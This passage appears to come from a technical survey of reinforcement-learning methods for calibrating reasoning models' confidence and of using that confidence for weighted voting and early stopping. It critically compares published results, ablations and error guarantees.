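| Average of the five | 62.1% → 61.8% | 0.130 | 0.189 | 0.091 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 38.0% → 38.9% | 0.130 | 0.218 | 0.051 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 49.0% → 49.7% | 0.154 | 0.404 | 0.145 |

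On average, RLCM's ECE was 0.039 lower than GRPO's, with almost no loss of accuracy. It was also slightly below the starting model's ECE of 0.101, whereas GRPO's was above it. Overconfidence fell by a larger proportion, with PCE at 0.036 against 0.065 for GRPO. Calibration error rose on AMC, although Wang and colleagues describe the reduction as consistent.

RLCR did best on MATH-500, where RLCM's error consists entirely of underconfidence. RLCM's average confidence there works out at 0.76, for a model that is right 89% of the time, while RLCR's is 0.95. On AIME 2025, the two averages are 0.48 and 0.68. Both methods thus lower their confidence by about the same amount from the easiest test to the hardest, and RLCR stays about 0.2 higher. That offset helps on an easy test and hurts on a hard one. Subtracting a constant from RLCR's confidences would remove much of its disadvantage on the hard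 tests. (An appendix to the paper mentions a collapse of RLCR's confidences towards low values, which is hard to reconcile with a table in which RLCR is overconfident on every test.)

Outside mathematics, calibration improved most clearly in programming, where GRPO's confidence was almost always too low and RLCM's was slightly too high but much closer to its actual accuracy. On logic questions the difference is small. On GPQA's science questions, one version of the paper reports an ECE of 0.110 for GRPO, while another reports 0.054 for GRPO and 0.044 for RLCM, so RLCM's lower figure is weak evidence of an improvement.

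The researchers tested calibration before the end of the trace by forcing answers at a range of token budgets on the five mathematics sets. RLCM matched the most accurate baseline at every budget and had the lowest ECE at nearly all of them. This is the most direct evidence that a process reward can train calibrated confidence throughout the reasoning. The comparison with GRPO is more informative than the one with RLCR, because GRPO's probe was also trained on forced answers at regular cuts. RLCR was trained to state a confidence only after finishing, so interrupting it puts it at a disadvantage.

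RLCM also changed the reasoning less than GRPO did. Wang and colleagues counted phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" in traces for AIME 2025. GRPO made these phrases much rarer relative to the length of the text, while RLCM stayed close to the starting model. Counting phrases is a crude method, since a model can write "wait" without reconsidering anything, but the result fits the idea that outcome-only training favours traces that go straight to a conclusion.

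### Does the placement matter, or the margin?

RLCM differs from RLCR in where and how it rewards confidence. An ablation varies these two factors separately, keeping the same weight of 0.1 and training the same kind of probe alongside the model. The bottom row of the table shows the ordinary GRPO model, whose probe the researchers trained afterwards. The last column shows average accuracy across the three tests.

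| Calibration reward | ECE, OlympiadBench | ECE, AIME 2024 | ECE, AIME 2025 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score at the end | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.317 | 47.5% |
| "Margin" at the end | 0.126 | 0.122 | 0.201 | 43.7% |
| Brier score along the trace | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.171 | 46.4% |
| Margin along the trace (RLCM) | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.123 | 47.1% |
| None (GRPO) | 0.096 | 0.108 | 0.195 | 47.3% |

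On AIME 2024, moving the Brier reward from the end to the cuts lowered ECE from 0.224 to 0.064. Replacing the Brier reward with the margin then lowered ECE by only another 0.003, so nearly all the improvement came from the placement. On the other two tests, placement accounted for about three quarters of the improvement.

These shares depend on which change comes first. If we first switch to the margin at the end of the trace, that switch accounts for 0.102 of the total 0.163 on AIME 2024, and placement accounts for the remaining 0.061. Each change has a large effect on its own, and the effects overlap. Averaged over the two orders, placement has the larger effect on all three tests.

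The second row is also a poor test of the margin. With a single point there is nothing to subtract, so that version rewards confidence when the answer is right and ignores it when the answer is wrong. Its accuracy was three to four points lower than the Brier version's. Comparing the two rewards along the trace is a better test, and there the margin gives a lower ECE by 0.032, 0.003 and 0.048. We should treat the smaller differences with caution because the AIME sets are so small, even with 32 sampled answers per problem.

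The bottom row complicates this account because GRPO, which has no calibration reward, had a lower ECE on all three tests than either reward applied at the end of the trace. Either those rewards harmed calibration, or a probe trained alongside the model does worse than one trained on the finished model. Part of the large effect of placement therefore only brought ECE back to GRPO's level. Compared with GRPO, the Brier reward applied along the trace lowered ECE on the two AIME sets and made no real difference on OlympiadBench, while RLCM lowered it on all three.

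Even that comparison confounds the effect of the reward with the quality of the probe. GRPO's probe was trained on 640 traces, eight for each of 80 problems, which gave about 10,000 labelled cuts. RLCM's probe was trained on new traces at every step. With a batch size of 32, that makes at least 19,200 traces over 600 steps, 30 times as many. A probe with so much more data should be better calibrated even if the margin did nothing. The missing control is RLCM with the margin's weight set to zero, so that the probe trains alongside the model without influencing it. Training equally good probes on the RLCR and C²GSPG models would also help, since the main comparison takes RLCR's confidence from its text and C²GSPG's from token probabilities.

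### What the margin actually rewards

The margin is not a proper scoring rule. If a single cut has a 60% chance of landing in the upper group and the probe reports $q$, the expected reward is $0.6q-0.4q=0.2q$, which is highest at $q=1$. If the chance were 40%, the best report would be 0. A probe trained on this reward would learn to report only 0 or 1.

RLCM avoids this problem because the margin trains only the language model. The probe trains on its own proper loss, which keeps its outputs close to the observed success rates. The model can't set its confidence directly, so it can only increase the margin by writing traces for which the probe's confidences differ more between the two groups. When a trace has cuts in both groups, the margin also doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence. Raising all four confidences in the first example by 0.2 leaves the margin at 0.35. The calibration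 of the final numbers must therefore come from the probe's loss, though the margin can make the reasoning easier to judge.

If every cut in a trace has a success rate at or above the threshold of one half, the margin is just the average confidence, so the model earns more reward by raising the probe's output, even if its confidence was already right. If every cut falls below one half, the reward pushes confidence down in the same way. Easy and very hard problems will often produce such one-sided traces. In principle, a model could learn phrases that raise the probe's output without improving its chances of success. Continuing to train the probe should weaken such tricks, but only after they appear in the data.

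As a side effect, the margin rewards reaching the answer early, somewhat as AnytimeReasoner does, which may explain why accuracy was maintained. With the same four confidences as before, a trace that succeeds at every cut earns a margin of 0.525, the example trace earns 0.35, and a trace that fails at every cut earns −0.525. The Brier reward along the trace does not favor early answers, since a perfectly calibrated trace loses nothing whether it succeeds or fails. RLCM was about one point more accurate than the version trained with the Brier reward on OlympiadBench and AIME 2025, and equally accurate on AIME 2024.

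The threshold also discards information, because it treats success rates of 0.5 and 1 the same but puts 0.25 and 0.5 in opposite groups. With only four forced answers per prefix, many prefixes are put in the wrong group. For example, a prefix with a true success rate of 0.4 gets at least two right answers, and so lands in the upper group, 52% of the time. These errors partly average out over many traces. More forced answers would reduce them and still take much less compute than full continuations.

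### Stating a confidence in the reasoning

RLCM's confidence exists only in a probe, so a user without access to the model's internals never sees it. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, work with written numbers instead. Their model states two confidences: one that its reasoning is sound and one that its answer is right. It writes both once, after the answer, so the method doesn't track confidence along the trace. With $z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $c_a$ for the confidence in the answer and $c_r$ for the confidence in the reasoning, the reward is

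$$z-(z-c_a)^2-\begin{cases}0.4\,(c_a-c_r)^2 & \text{if } z=1\\ 0.15\,c_r^2 & \text{if } z=0.\end{cases}$$

The first two terms are RLCR's reward. The new term penalises a gap between the model's confidence in its answer and its confidence in its reasoning when the answer is right, and penalises confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. If the model reports 0.9 for its answer and 0.6 for its reasoning, its reward is 0.954 for a right answer, compared with 0.99 under RLCR, and −0.864 for a wrong one, compared with −0.81.

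This reward doesn't check the reasoning. If a model is right 70% of the time and can't tell which answers are right, it maximizes its expected reward by reporting confidence of about 0.67 in the answer and 0.58 in the reasoning. The true chance of a right answer is 0.7, so the reward is not quite proper, though the bias is small and toward underconfidence. Both reports depend only on the chance of a right answer, so RL-ARC is an outcome reward on two numbers and not a process reward, despite the second number's name.

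Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics and tested them on mathematics and on six other sets of reasoning and factual questions.

| Model and tests | Accuracy, RLCR → RL-ARC | ECE, RLCR → RL-ARC | AUROC, RLCR → RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 54.8% → 56.5% | 0.22 → 0.18 | 0.58 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other | 46.0% → 47.3% | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.54 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.0% → 66.1% | 0.16 → 0.15 | 0.76 → 0.83 |
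| Qwen3-8B, other | 51.0% → 51.6% | 0.22 → 0.17 | 0.66 → 0.69 |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B, mathematics | 52.1% → 56.7% | 0.29 → 0.25 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B, other | 42.1% → 43.3% | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.64 → 0.64 |

ECE fell in every row. A few answers can shift the mathematics averages, because a 30-problem AIME set has the same weight as a set of 1,000 problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, 1.3 of the 1.7 points gained in accuracy come from solving four AIME 2024 problems instead of two. Most of the other tests are large, so the improvement on them is better evidence.

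For Qwen2.5-7B, though, the gain has little to do with recognising which answers are wrong. As a control, Lee and Lee randomly shuffled RL-ARC's confidences among its answers. ECE on the other tests rose only from 0.16 to 0.19, still no worse than RLCR's unshuffled 0.20. They correctly conclude that a flatter spread of confidences can't explain the whole gain, but it seems to explain most of it. The AUROC of 0.54 is also barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Qwen3-8B's confidences are more informative.

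The ablation raises doubts about the role of the confidence stated during the reasoning. ECE on the other tests was 0.15 with only the penalty for wrong answers and 0.16 with both new terms. With only the term for right answers it was 0.21, about the same as with neither. The penalty for wrong answers therefore accounts for the better calibration. But when that term acts alone, the best confidence to state during the reasoning is always 0, however good the reasoning is. The term's effect on the later confidence must therefore be indirect, perhaps because a model that has just written a low number tends to write a lower one next. A heavier penalty on confident wrong answers might work as well, without asking for confidence during the reasoning.

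Lee and Lee also used another language model to judge the reasoning. RL-ARC's confidence in the reasoning was better calibrated than RLCR's by this model's judgements, and right answers with faulty reasoning were less common. They warn that the judge makes mistakes.

One of their baselines, Behavioral Calibration, comes closer to stated confidence throughout the reasoning because it combines confidences that the model expresses over the course of the trace. On the other tests, its ECE was slightly worse than RLCR's with Qwen2.5-7B (0.22) and clearly worse with Qwen3-8B (0.31), so expressing confidence more often is evidently not enough by itself.

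### Confidence before and after reasoning

If a model states its confidence at two points, the two numbers should have different targets. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), from Cohere Labs, the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere, applies this idea to confidence stated before reasoning and after answering. Before reasoning, the model knows only the question, so it can only estimate how often it solves such a question. After answering, it can judge the particular solution. CALIBER therefore trains the first confidence towards the success rate of the whole group of rollouts, as RLCC does, and the second towards the correctness of the model's answer, as RLCR does.

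The reward adds correctness, the right format and a squared-error term for each confidence, all with equal weight. At first, training with this reward failed because the first confidence collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. If all 32 rollouts for a question start with "0.8", they get the same reward for that number, which gives GRPO no signal for improving it. The rewards for correctness and for the second confidence vary far more, so they dominated. Finlay and colleagues solved this by training the first confidence alone for 400 of the 500 steps in a 7-billion-parameter model and for 100 steps in a 30-billion-parameter one.

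The next table gives the ECE of the last confidence stated. The baselines are simplified versions of earlier methods that state a single confidence, and the table shows only the best baseline on each test. The swapped version trains each confidence towards the other's target.

| Test and model | Best single confidence | Swapped targets | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 0.059 | 0.024 | 0.028 |
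| GPQA, 7B | 0.127 | 0.123 | 0.093 |
| TriviaQA, 7B | 0.121 | 0.128 | 0.082 |
| SimpleQA, 7B | 0.464 | 0.529 | 0.296 |
| Mathematics, 30B | 0.023 | 0.087 | 0.022 |
| GPQA, 30B | 0.090 | 0.143 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA, 30B | 0.119 | 0.256 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA, 30B | 0.374 | 0.536 | 0.399 |

CALIBER was best or nearly best everywhere, and its accuracy in mathematics was within two points of outcome-only training. The mathematics results are somewhat optimistic for every method because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which checkpoint to report. They did not use the other three tests to make that choice. A low ECE does not guarantee that confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. In mathematics at 30 billion parameters, the lowest ECE for a single confidence comes from a method that states its confidence only before reasoning, but its AUROC is 0.508, close to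 chance, compared with 0.797 for CALIBER.

RLCR is the most informative baseline because it trains the same final confidence towards the same target and lacks only the confidence stated before reasoning. CALIBER had a lower ECE than RLCR in all eight comparisons, for instance 0.025 against 0.130 on GPQA with the larger model, so stating a confidence before reasoning seems to improve the one stated afterwards. But the training schedules also differ. The smaller CALIBER model had the correctness reward for only 100 steps, a fifth as long as RLCR, and outcome rewards may themselves affect confidence.

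The swapped targets did worse on all six comparisons outside mathematics, as Finlay and colleagues predicted. Here, too, the schedule may matter for the larger model. They describe 400 warm-up steps for the swapped version. That matches CALIBER's schedule for the 7-billion-parameter model, but it leaves the larger swapped model a quarter as many joint training steps as the larger CALIBER model had.

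The change between the two confidences helps indicate whether a particular answer is right. In one problem, 196 people have the flu after two rounds, and the task is to find how many people each patient infects per round. The smaller model started with a confidence of 0.8, set up an equation with no whole-number solution, guessed 14 and lowered its confidence to 0.3. On mathematics problems, its average confidence rose from 0.79 to 0.84 when the answer was right and fell from 0.63 to 0.55 when it was wrong.

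Finlay and colleagues suggest that the first confidence helps on unfamiliar questions because it reflects how hard a question looks. The smaller model's results partly support this, since its first confidence averages about 0.4 on SimpleQA's obscure facts. But the larger model's first confidence hardly changes with difficulty. It averages about 0.93 in mathematics, where the model is right 82% of the time, and 0.88 on SimpleQA, where it is right 5% of the time. It is also nearly the same for right and wrong answers. An accurate first estimate therefore can't be what helps the larger model's final confidence on unfamiliar questions.

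### From a probe to a stated confidence

CALIBER and RL-ARC both use reinforcement learning to change a number that the model samples as text. This doesn't always work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* tested several versions of RLCR's reward on Qwen3-14B, with 32 rollouts per factual question, before settling on another approach. In the longest run, of 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. ECE moved between 0.12 and 0.22 only because accuracy changed. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly, so the failure may be due more to the settings than to the reward. Still, it is consistent with Fan and colleagues' argument that a reward alone does little to guide a sampled number.

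Supervised fine-tuning from the same checkpoint worked much better. It taught the model to state the confidence that a probe had read from its hidden states, and ECE on the same kind of question was 0.031. The same method might make RLCM's confidence visible to users. RLCM's probe already produces a number at every cut, and fine-tuning could teach the model to state that number during the reasoning. Each stated confidence would then have its own target, which neither RL-ARC nor CALIBER provides. Whether stating these numbers would disturb the reasoning is an open question.

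## What does calibrated confidence gain when computation is spent at test time?

Calibrated confidence helps users judge how far to trust an answer. A program could also use confidence to improve answers or save computation, by choosing between samples or stopping a model that has reasoned for long enough. So far, the gains in accuracy from using confidence are small. Sampling several answers and taking a majority vote typically adds five to ten points, and weighting the votes by confidence usually adds less than two more. Early stopping has more potential, but it doesn't strictly require calibration, because a threshold tuned on held-out questions can make up for badly scaled confidences.

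### What each use requires

Suppose a model answers a question five times. Three rollouts give answer A, with confidences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and two give answer B, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. A majority vote picks A, but picking the most confident rollout gives B. A weighted vote, which adds up the confidences for each answer, also picks B, by 1.7 to 0.8.

Now suppose the model reports no confidence below 0.5, so that each confidence $c$ becomes $0.5+0.5c$. The order hasn't changed, so the most confident rollout still gives B. But A's total is now 0.65 + 0.65 + 0.60 = 1.90 and B's is 0.95 + 0.90 = 1.85, so the weighted vote switches to A. Picking the most confident rollout depends only on the order, so applying the same increasing function to every confidence doesn't change the choice. A weighted vote also depends on the ratios between the confidences, so multiplying them all by the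 same positive constant leaves the result unchanged, but other increasing functions can change it.

Using confidence to decide when to stop a model is more demanding. If a program stops the model at a confidence of 0.9 and a user expects 90% of the answers to be right, the confidences have to be calibrated probabilities. Otherwise, someone has to use held-out questions to find the threshold that gives 90% accuracy. Park and colleagues' instance-adaptive scaling also needs calibrated probabilities because it uses them directly to calculate the number of samples.

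ECE and AUROC are poor guides to how well confidence-weighted voting will work, because they pool answers to many questions, whereas a vote compares answers to the same question. If a model's confidence in every rollout equals its success rate on that question, its ECE is zero, and its AUROC is high if some questions are much easier than others. But all votes on a question then have equal weight, so the weighted vote is the same as a majority vote. RLCC trains confidence towards this target, so it can't help with voting.

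### Votes weighted by confidence

Damani and colleagues tested voting with the RLCR model they had trained on HotpotQA. On average over that dataset and six others, a vote weighted by stated confidence was more accurate than a majority vote or the single most confident answer. It also beat two methods that used the likelihood of the generated text instead.

If only one answer to a question can be right, a model's confidences in the different answers should add up to at most 1 to be consistent. On HotpotQA the sums clustered around 1, but on unfamiliar datasets they were often higher. This overconfidence needn't harm a confidence-weighted vote if it inflates the confidence in every answer to a question by a similar factor. Averaging several of the model's assessments of the same answer improved the Brier score only modestly, because the assessments mostly agreed.

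Wang, Zuo and colleagues compared voting for RLCM, GRPO and RLCR. The table gives average accuracy across their benchmarks.

| Model | Single answer | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Gain from voting | Gain from weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCM | 62.7% | 73.3% | 74.8% | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| GRPO | 62.9% | 71.9% | 72.3% | +9.0 | +0.4 |
| RLCR | 58.9% | 68.3% | 67.5% | +9.4 | −0.8 |

RLCM gained seven times as much from voting as from weighting the votes by confidence. With weighted votes, it was 2.5 points ahead of GRPO, but it was already 1.4 points ahead under a majority vote, which ignores confidence. More than half of its lead must therefore come from the answers themselves. Its rollouts may have shared fewer mistakes, or the difference may be due to chance.

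Weighting votes by confidence helped RLCR in Damani's tests and hurt it slightly here. The two RLCR models had different starting points and training data, so the results don't contradict each other. Wang, Zuo and colleagues blame the coarseness of the written confidences, which take only a few values and barely distinguish better rollouts from worse ones. Uninformative weights only add noise to a vote. Weighting had the most effect on the AIME sets and OlympiadBench, where rollouts disagree more often. On MATH-500, even always choosing the best sample would have gained little.

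### Training confidence for voting

In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate its confidence specifically for use at test time. After the model answers, a prompt asks whether the answer is correct, and the confidence is the probability the model assigns to the token "Yes". This takes about as much computation as generating ten more tokens.

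The training needs no known answers. The model answers each training question several times, and the confidence target for each answer is its share of the weighted vote. In the example with five rollouts, the target would be 0.32 for A and 0.68 for B. After training, a single response can include a confidence estimate that would otherwise require many samples. But the target measures agreement, not correctness, so the model also learns to be confident in mistakes it makes consistently.

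Training improved calibration much more than it improved voting accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.55 to 0.10. The untrained model was right 89% of the time, so most of its calibration error was underconfidence. In a confidence-weighted vote over 16 answers, accuracy was 90.5% with the untrained model's confidences and 90.8% with the trained model's. A plain majority vote scored 91.2%.

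The pattern was similar across three models and three tests, with all methods voting on the same answers:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single answer | 75.5% |
| Majority vote | 81.2% |
| Weighted by the untrained model's confidence | 81.7% |
| Weighted by the trained model's confidence | 81.9% |

Training added little even to the largest gain from weighting, which came on MathQA's mathematics questions with a Llama model. Accuracy was 81.0% with a majority vote, 83.4% with votes weighted by untrained confidence and 83.6% with votes weighted by trained confidence.

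Pooled measures can be misleading. On an object-counting test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had an ECE of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.68 after training. Yet best-of-16, apparently using the same confidence, was right only 54.0% of the time, compared with 61.2% for a single answer and 70.8% for a majority vote. The confidence scores separated easy questions from hard ones, but they seem to have favoured wrong answers within a question.

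Huang and colleagues also report that weighted voting needed 94% fewer samples than majority voting to reach 85.0% on MathQA. Ratios like this look dramatic because majority voting improves very slowly after the first few samples, so a lead of one percentage point can correspond to hundreds of samples.

Another experiment used early stopping, which samples answers until one reaches a confidence threshold. With a budget of 16 samples, its reported accuracy is identical to that of weighted voting in eight of nine cases. Two different rules are unlikely to agree so closely, so the program may fall back on a weighted vote when no answer reaches the threshold. That makes it hard to tell how much the stopping rule itself contributes.

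### Discarding unpromising traces

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, got larger gains by discarding most of the traces before the vote. Their method, DeepConf, needs no training. It scores each position $i$ in a trace by the model's $k$ most probable next tokens:

$$C_i=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j).$$

The score is 3.08 when the top three tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and 1.11 when they have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high score means one token dominates. The score can exceed 1 and isn't a probability of being right, so calibration in the usual sense doesn't apply to it.

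Average confidence over a whole trace can hide a short stretch where the reasoning broke down. DeepConf therefore averages over windows of about 2,000 tokens and scores a trace by its lowest-confidence windows or by its final stretch. It then keeps the highest-scoring traces and takes a score-weighted vote among them. The table averages the published results for 512 traces per question, across five tests for the first two models and four for the third.

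| Model | Single answer | Majority vote | Weighted, all traces | Weighted, best 10% by final stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 72.2% | 80.9% | 80.9% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.2% | 78.8% | 78.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.6% | 93.3% | 93.4% | 93.9% |

Weighting all the traces by their average score changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points on any test. Keeping only the best 10% is a much more extreme weighting, and it made a real difference for one of the three models. On HMMT, a mathematics competition, it raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy from 69.6% to 83.9%. But it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 92.9% to 88.9% on the same problems, which Fu and colleagues attribute to confident mistakes. Keeping the best 90% was safer but gained less than half a point on average. The paper's most prominent result is 99.9% on AIME 2025, against 97.0% for a majority vote, a difference of about one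 problem out of 30.

A second version of DeepConf saves computation by stopping low-confidence traces before they finish. It first completes 16 traces for the question and sets a cutoff that only the best 10% would pass. It then stops any new trace as soon as the confidence in one of its windows falls below the cutoff. Because the cutoff comes from other traces for the same question, the confidence scores need to rank traces well but don't need to be accurate probabilities. However, the method doesn't guarantee any particular error rate.

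On four mathematics competitions, this version of DeepConf used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a majority vote over 512 traces, while accuracy changed by −0.9 to +7.8 points. Some of the token reduction has little to do with confidence. DeepConf stops sampling once an answer has 95% of the weighted vote, whereas the baseline always completes 512 traces, even when the first 50 agree. A fairer baseline would also stop when its votes agree.

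Later papers test DeepConf on a smaller scale. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) uses it as a baseline with 32 traces per question, and *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) applies the filter to a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The best 10% of 32 traces is just three votes, so gains measured with 512 traces may not carry over to the number of traces most users can run.

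### Why a majority vote can beat a process reward model

Choosing the solution with the highest PRM score (best-of-N) is sometimes less accurate than a plain vote, even though running the PRM takes extra computation. Suppose 20 of 32 solutions reach the right answer. The vote is certain to succeed, but best-of-N fails if the PRM gives its top score to any of the other 12, because it doesn't count how many solutions agree. Voting does count agreement, but it doesn't take the quality of the reasoning into account.

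Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive the best way to combine the two. They assume that the model gives the right answer with probability $q$ and otherwise picks evenly among $m-1$ wrong ones. They also assume that the solutions are independent and that the PRM's score $p$ depends only on whether a solution is right. Under the hypothesis that a given answer is right, each solution with that answer contributes a likelihood of $q\,P(p\mid\text{right})$, and every other solution contributes $\frac{1-q}{m-1}P(p\mid\text{wrong})$. Taking logarithms and dropping the terms that are the same for every answer gives a vote in which each solution has the weight

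$$w=\log\frac{P(p\mid\text{right})}{P(p\mid\text{wrong})}+\log\frac{q(m-1)}{1-q}.$$

If $q=0.4$ and there are five possible answers, the second term is 0.98. A score three times as common among right solutions as among wrong ones then gives a weight of 1.10 + 0.98 = 2.08, while a score ten times as common among wrong solutions gives −2.30 + 0.98 = −1.32. A solution with a negative weight counts against its own answer, and more solutions like it make that answer even less likely. Neither best-of-N nor an ordinary weighted vote can use this evidence. If the PRM is uninformative, the first term is zero and all weights are equal, so the rule becomes a majority vote as long as $q$ is above $1/m$.

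The formula also indicates what calibration could add to a vote. Suppose $c$ is the true probability that a solution with this score is right, given the model's success rate on the question. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of $c$ equal the first term of the weight plus $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, so the weight simplifies to

$$w=\log\frac{c}{1-c}+\log(m-1).$$

When confidence is calibrated, the best weight for each rollout's vote is the log-odds of its confidence plus a constant, rather than the confidence itself. If A and B were the only possible answers in the example with five rollouts, A would score −3.08 and B would score +3.58. The ordinary weighted vote also picks B, but it counts a confidence of 0.2 as weak support for A when it is evidence against A.

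The assumptions favor voting. If wrong answers are spread evenly and $q$ is above $1/m$, a majority vote is nearly always right given enough samples. The theory leaves out the main reason voting fails, which is that real models often repeat the same mistake.

In practice, nobody knows the distributions in the formula. Kuang and colleagues' most successful method uses the log-odds of the PRM's score minus a constant. They choose the constant for each pair of language model and PRM using 100 or 1,000 labelled questions. The table shows accuracy on MATH problems with 32 solutions each, averaged over five language models.

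| PRM | Best-of-32 | Majority vote | Weighted by raw score | Weighted by adjusted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 52.7% | 57.1% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 61.8% | 57.1% | 60.8% | 63.3% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 58.3% | 57.1% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 58.9% | 57.1% | 59.7% | 61.5% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 65.3% | 59.2% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

(A majority vote doesn't use the PRM, so its higher accuracy in the last row suggests that row used a different set of solutions.) The adjusted weights were best with every PRM, beating best-of-32 by 0.6 to 4.9 points. Kuang and colleagues stress that their method overtook voting by raw score with only 37% of the computation on MATH and 21% on MATH-500. The flat curves that inflate Huang's ratio also inflate these savings.

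Better estimates of success could raise accuracy further. A version of the method that follows the formula closely has to estimate $q$ for each question from the PRM's scores, and for most PRMs the estimate was off by more than 0.2 on average. Substituting the true success rate raised accuracy with Qwen-PRM-7B from 58.5% to 62.4%. A deployed system could not know this rate, which came from checking the same solutions used in the vote, but the result gives a rough ceiling for what calibrated success probabilities could contribute here.

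Kuang and colleagues also applied their method to a model's own confidence, measured with a yes-or-no question much like Huang's but without the training. On MATH-500, choosing the most confident answer scored only 36.7%. A majority vote and a vote weighted by raw confidence both scored 61.3%, and using the adjusted log-odds raised this to 62.0%.

### Stopping with a guaranteed error rate

Unlike voting, which uses computation to draw more samples, early stopping saves computation within a single trace by interrupting the model once its confidence is high enough. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Thinking* that choosing a confidence threshold would amount to choosing an error rate if the confidence were truly the probability of being right.

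Confidence with a low expected calibration error (ECE) can still be too high when a program uses it to decide when to stop. Suppose half of all traces hold the right answer throughout, the other half hold a wrong one, and a program checks the confidence ten times. At each check, 45% of the right traces and 5% of the wrong ones have a confidence of 0.9, and the rest have a lower one. Of the traces at 0.9 at any one check, 90% are right, so that value is perfectly calibrated. But if the program stops each trace the first time it reaches 0.9, a wrong trace has ten chances to be stopped. If the fluctuations are independent, 40% of the wrong traces reach 0.9 at some check, along with nearly all the right ones, and only 71% of the stopped answers are right. Real fluctuations are less independent, which would make the effect smaller.

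*Learn then Test* (2021) gives a way to choose a confidence threshold without treating the confidence as a probability. The method measures each candidate threshold's error rate on held-out questions with known answers, then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true error rate is above the target. The table shows a hypothetical case with 100 held-out questions, a target of 10% and a permitted failure probability of 5%.

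| Stop at confidence | Wrong answers out of 100 | Chance of so few if the true rate were 10% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.2% | accept |
| 0.90 | 4 | 2.4% | accept |
| 0.85 | 7 | 21% | reject, stop testing |
| 0.80 | 9 | – | not tested |

The procedure starts with the strictest threshold and ends at the first one that fails, so it chooses 0.90. Someone who merely looked for an observed error rate below 10% would choose 0.80, which might have done well by luck. With $R(\hat\lambda)$ for the true error rate at the chosen threshold, $\alpha$ for the target and $\delta$ for the permitted failure probability, the guarantee is

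$$\Pr\bigl(R(\hat\lambda)\le\alpha\bigr)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The guarantee holds because the procedure can choose a bad threshold only if it accepts the first bad one it tests, which happens with probability at most 5%.

The main assumption is that new questions come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, so a threshold tuned on school mathematics has no guarantee on research problems. The guarantee also concerns an average over questions, and an error rate of 10% overall could mean 2% on easy questions and 40% on hard ones. The 5% refers to the choice of held-out questions, so an unlucky selection can produce a threshold that stays bad for as long as people use it.

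A related method, conformal risk control, bounds the error rate averaged over possible held-out sets, but does not guarantee with high probability that a particular threshold is safe. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) uses it to decide whether a system should submit a finished answer, based on the answer's token probabilities from a single trace.

Controlling the error rate this way doesn't require good confidence. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the control of risk as independent of how good the underlying model is. If the confidence is uninformative, stopping early produces many errors at every lenient threshold, so only very strict thresholds pass the test and most traces run to their full length. The error rate stays within the target, but the user saves little or no computation. Applying an increasing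 function to all the confidences makes no difference, provided the candidate thresholds are transformed in the same way. To save computation, the confidence must separate right answers from wrong ones early in the trace.

Wang, Suresh and colleagues add a lower threshold for abandoning a trace. With only an upper threshold, a problem the model can't solve uses the whole budget because the confidence never gets high enough. A fixed lower threshold would stop only traces whose confidence falls, so theirs rises with the number of tokens used and eventually exceeds the confidence of a trace that stays flat.

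The method sets both thresholds by adding a safety margin to the observed error, which is simpler than running a series of tests but assumes that the error changes in only one direction as the threshold moves. The experiment used Qwen3-8B on 1,011 AIME problems from 1983 to 2025, with 50 problems used to set the thresholds in each of 40 random splits. The error often exceeded the target without the margin, but with it the error stayed below the target whether the stopping signal was confidence, a probe or the number of tokens used.

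The lower threshold saved little computation when three quarters of the problems were solvable, but it saved substantially more, at similar accuracy, when half or more were unsolvable. Thresholds chosen on mathematics problems also kept the error below the target on science questions, and vice versa, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. Thresholds transferred less well from short to long traces, particularly the lower one.

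Such a guarantee doesn't cover all errors equally. The error for the upper threshold is the share of all questions on which the model stops there with a wrong answer. If the model stops there on only half the questions, a 10% target allows 20% of those answers to be wrong. Wrong answers from traces that use the full budget don't count. For the lower threshold, the loss is the fraction of the remaining steps at which the model would have had the right answer. If it would have found the answer only in the last tenth of those steps, giving up counts as a loss of 0.1, even though the user never gets the correct answer.

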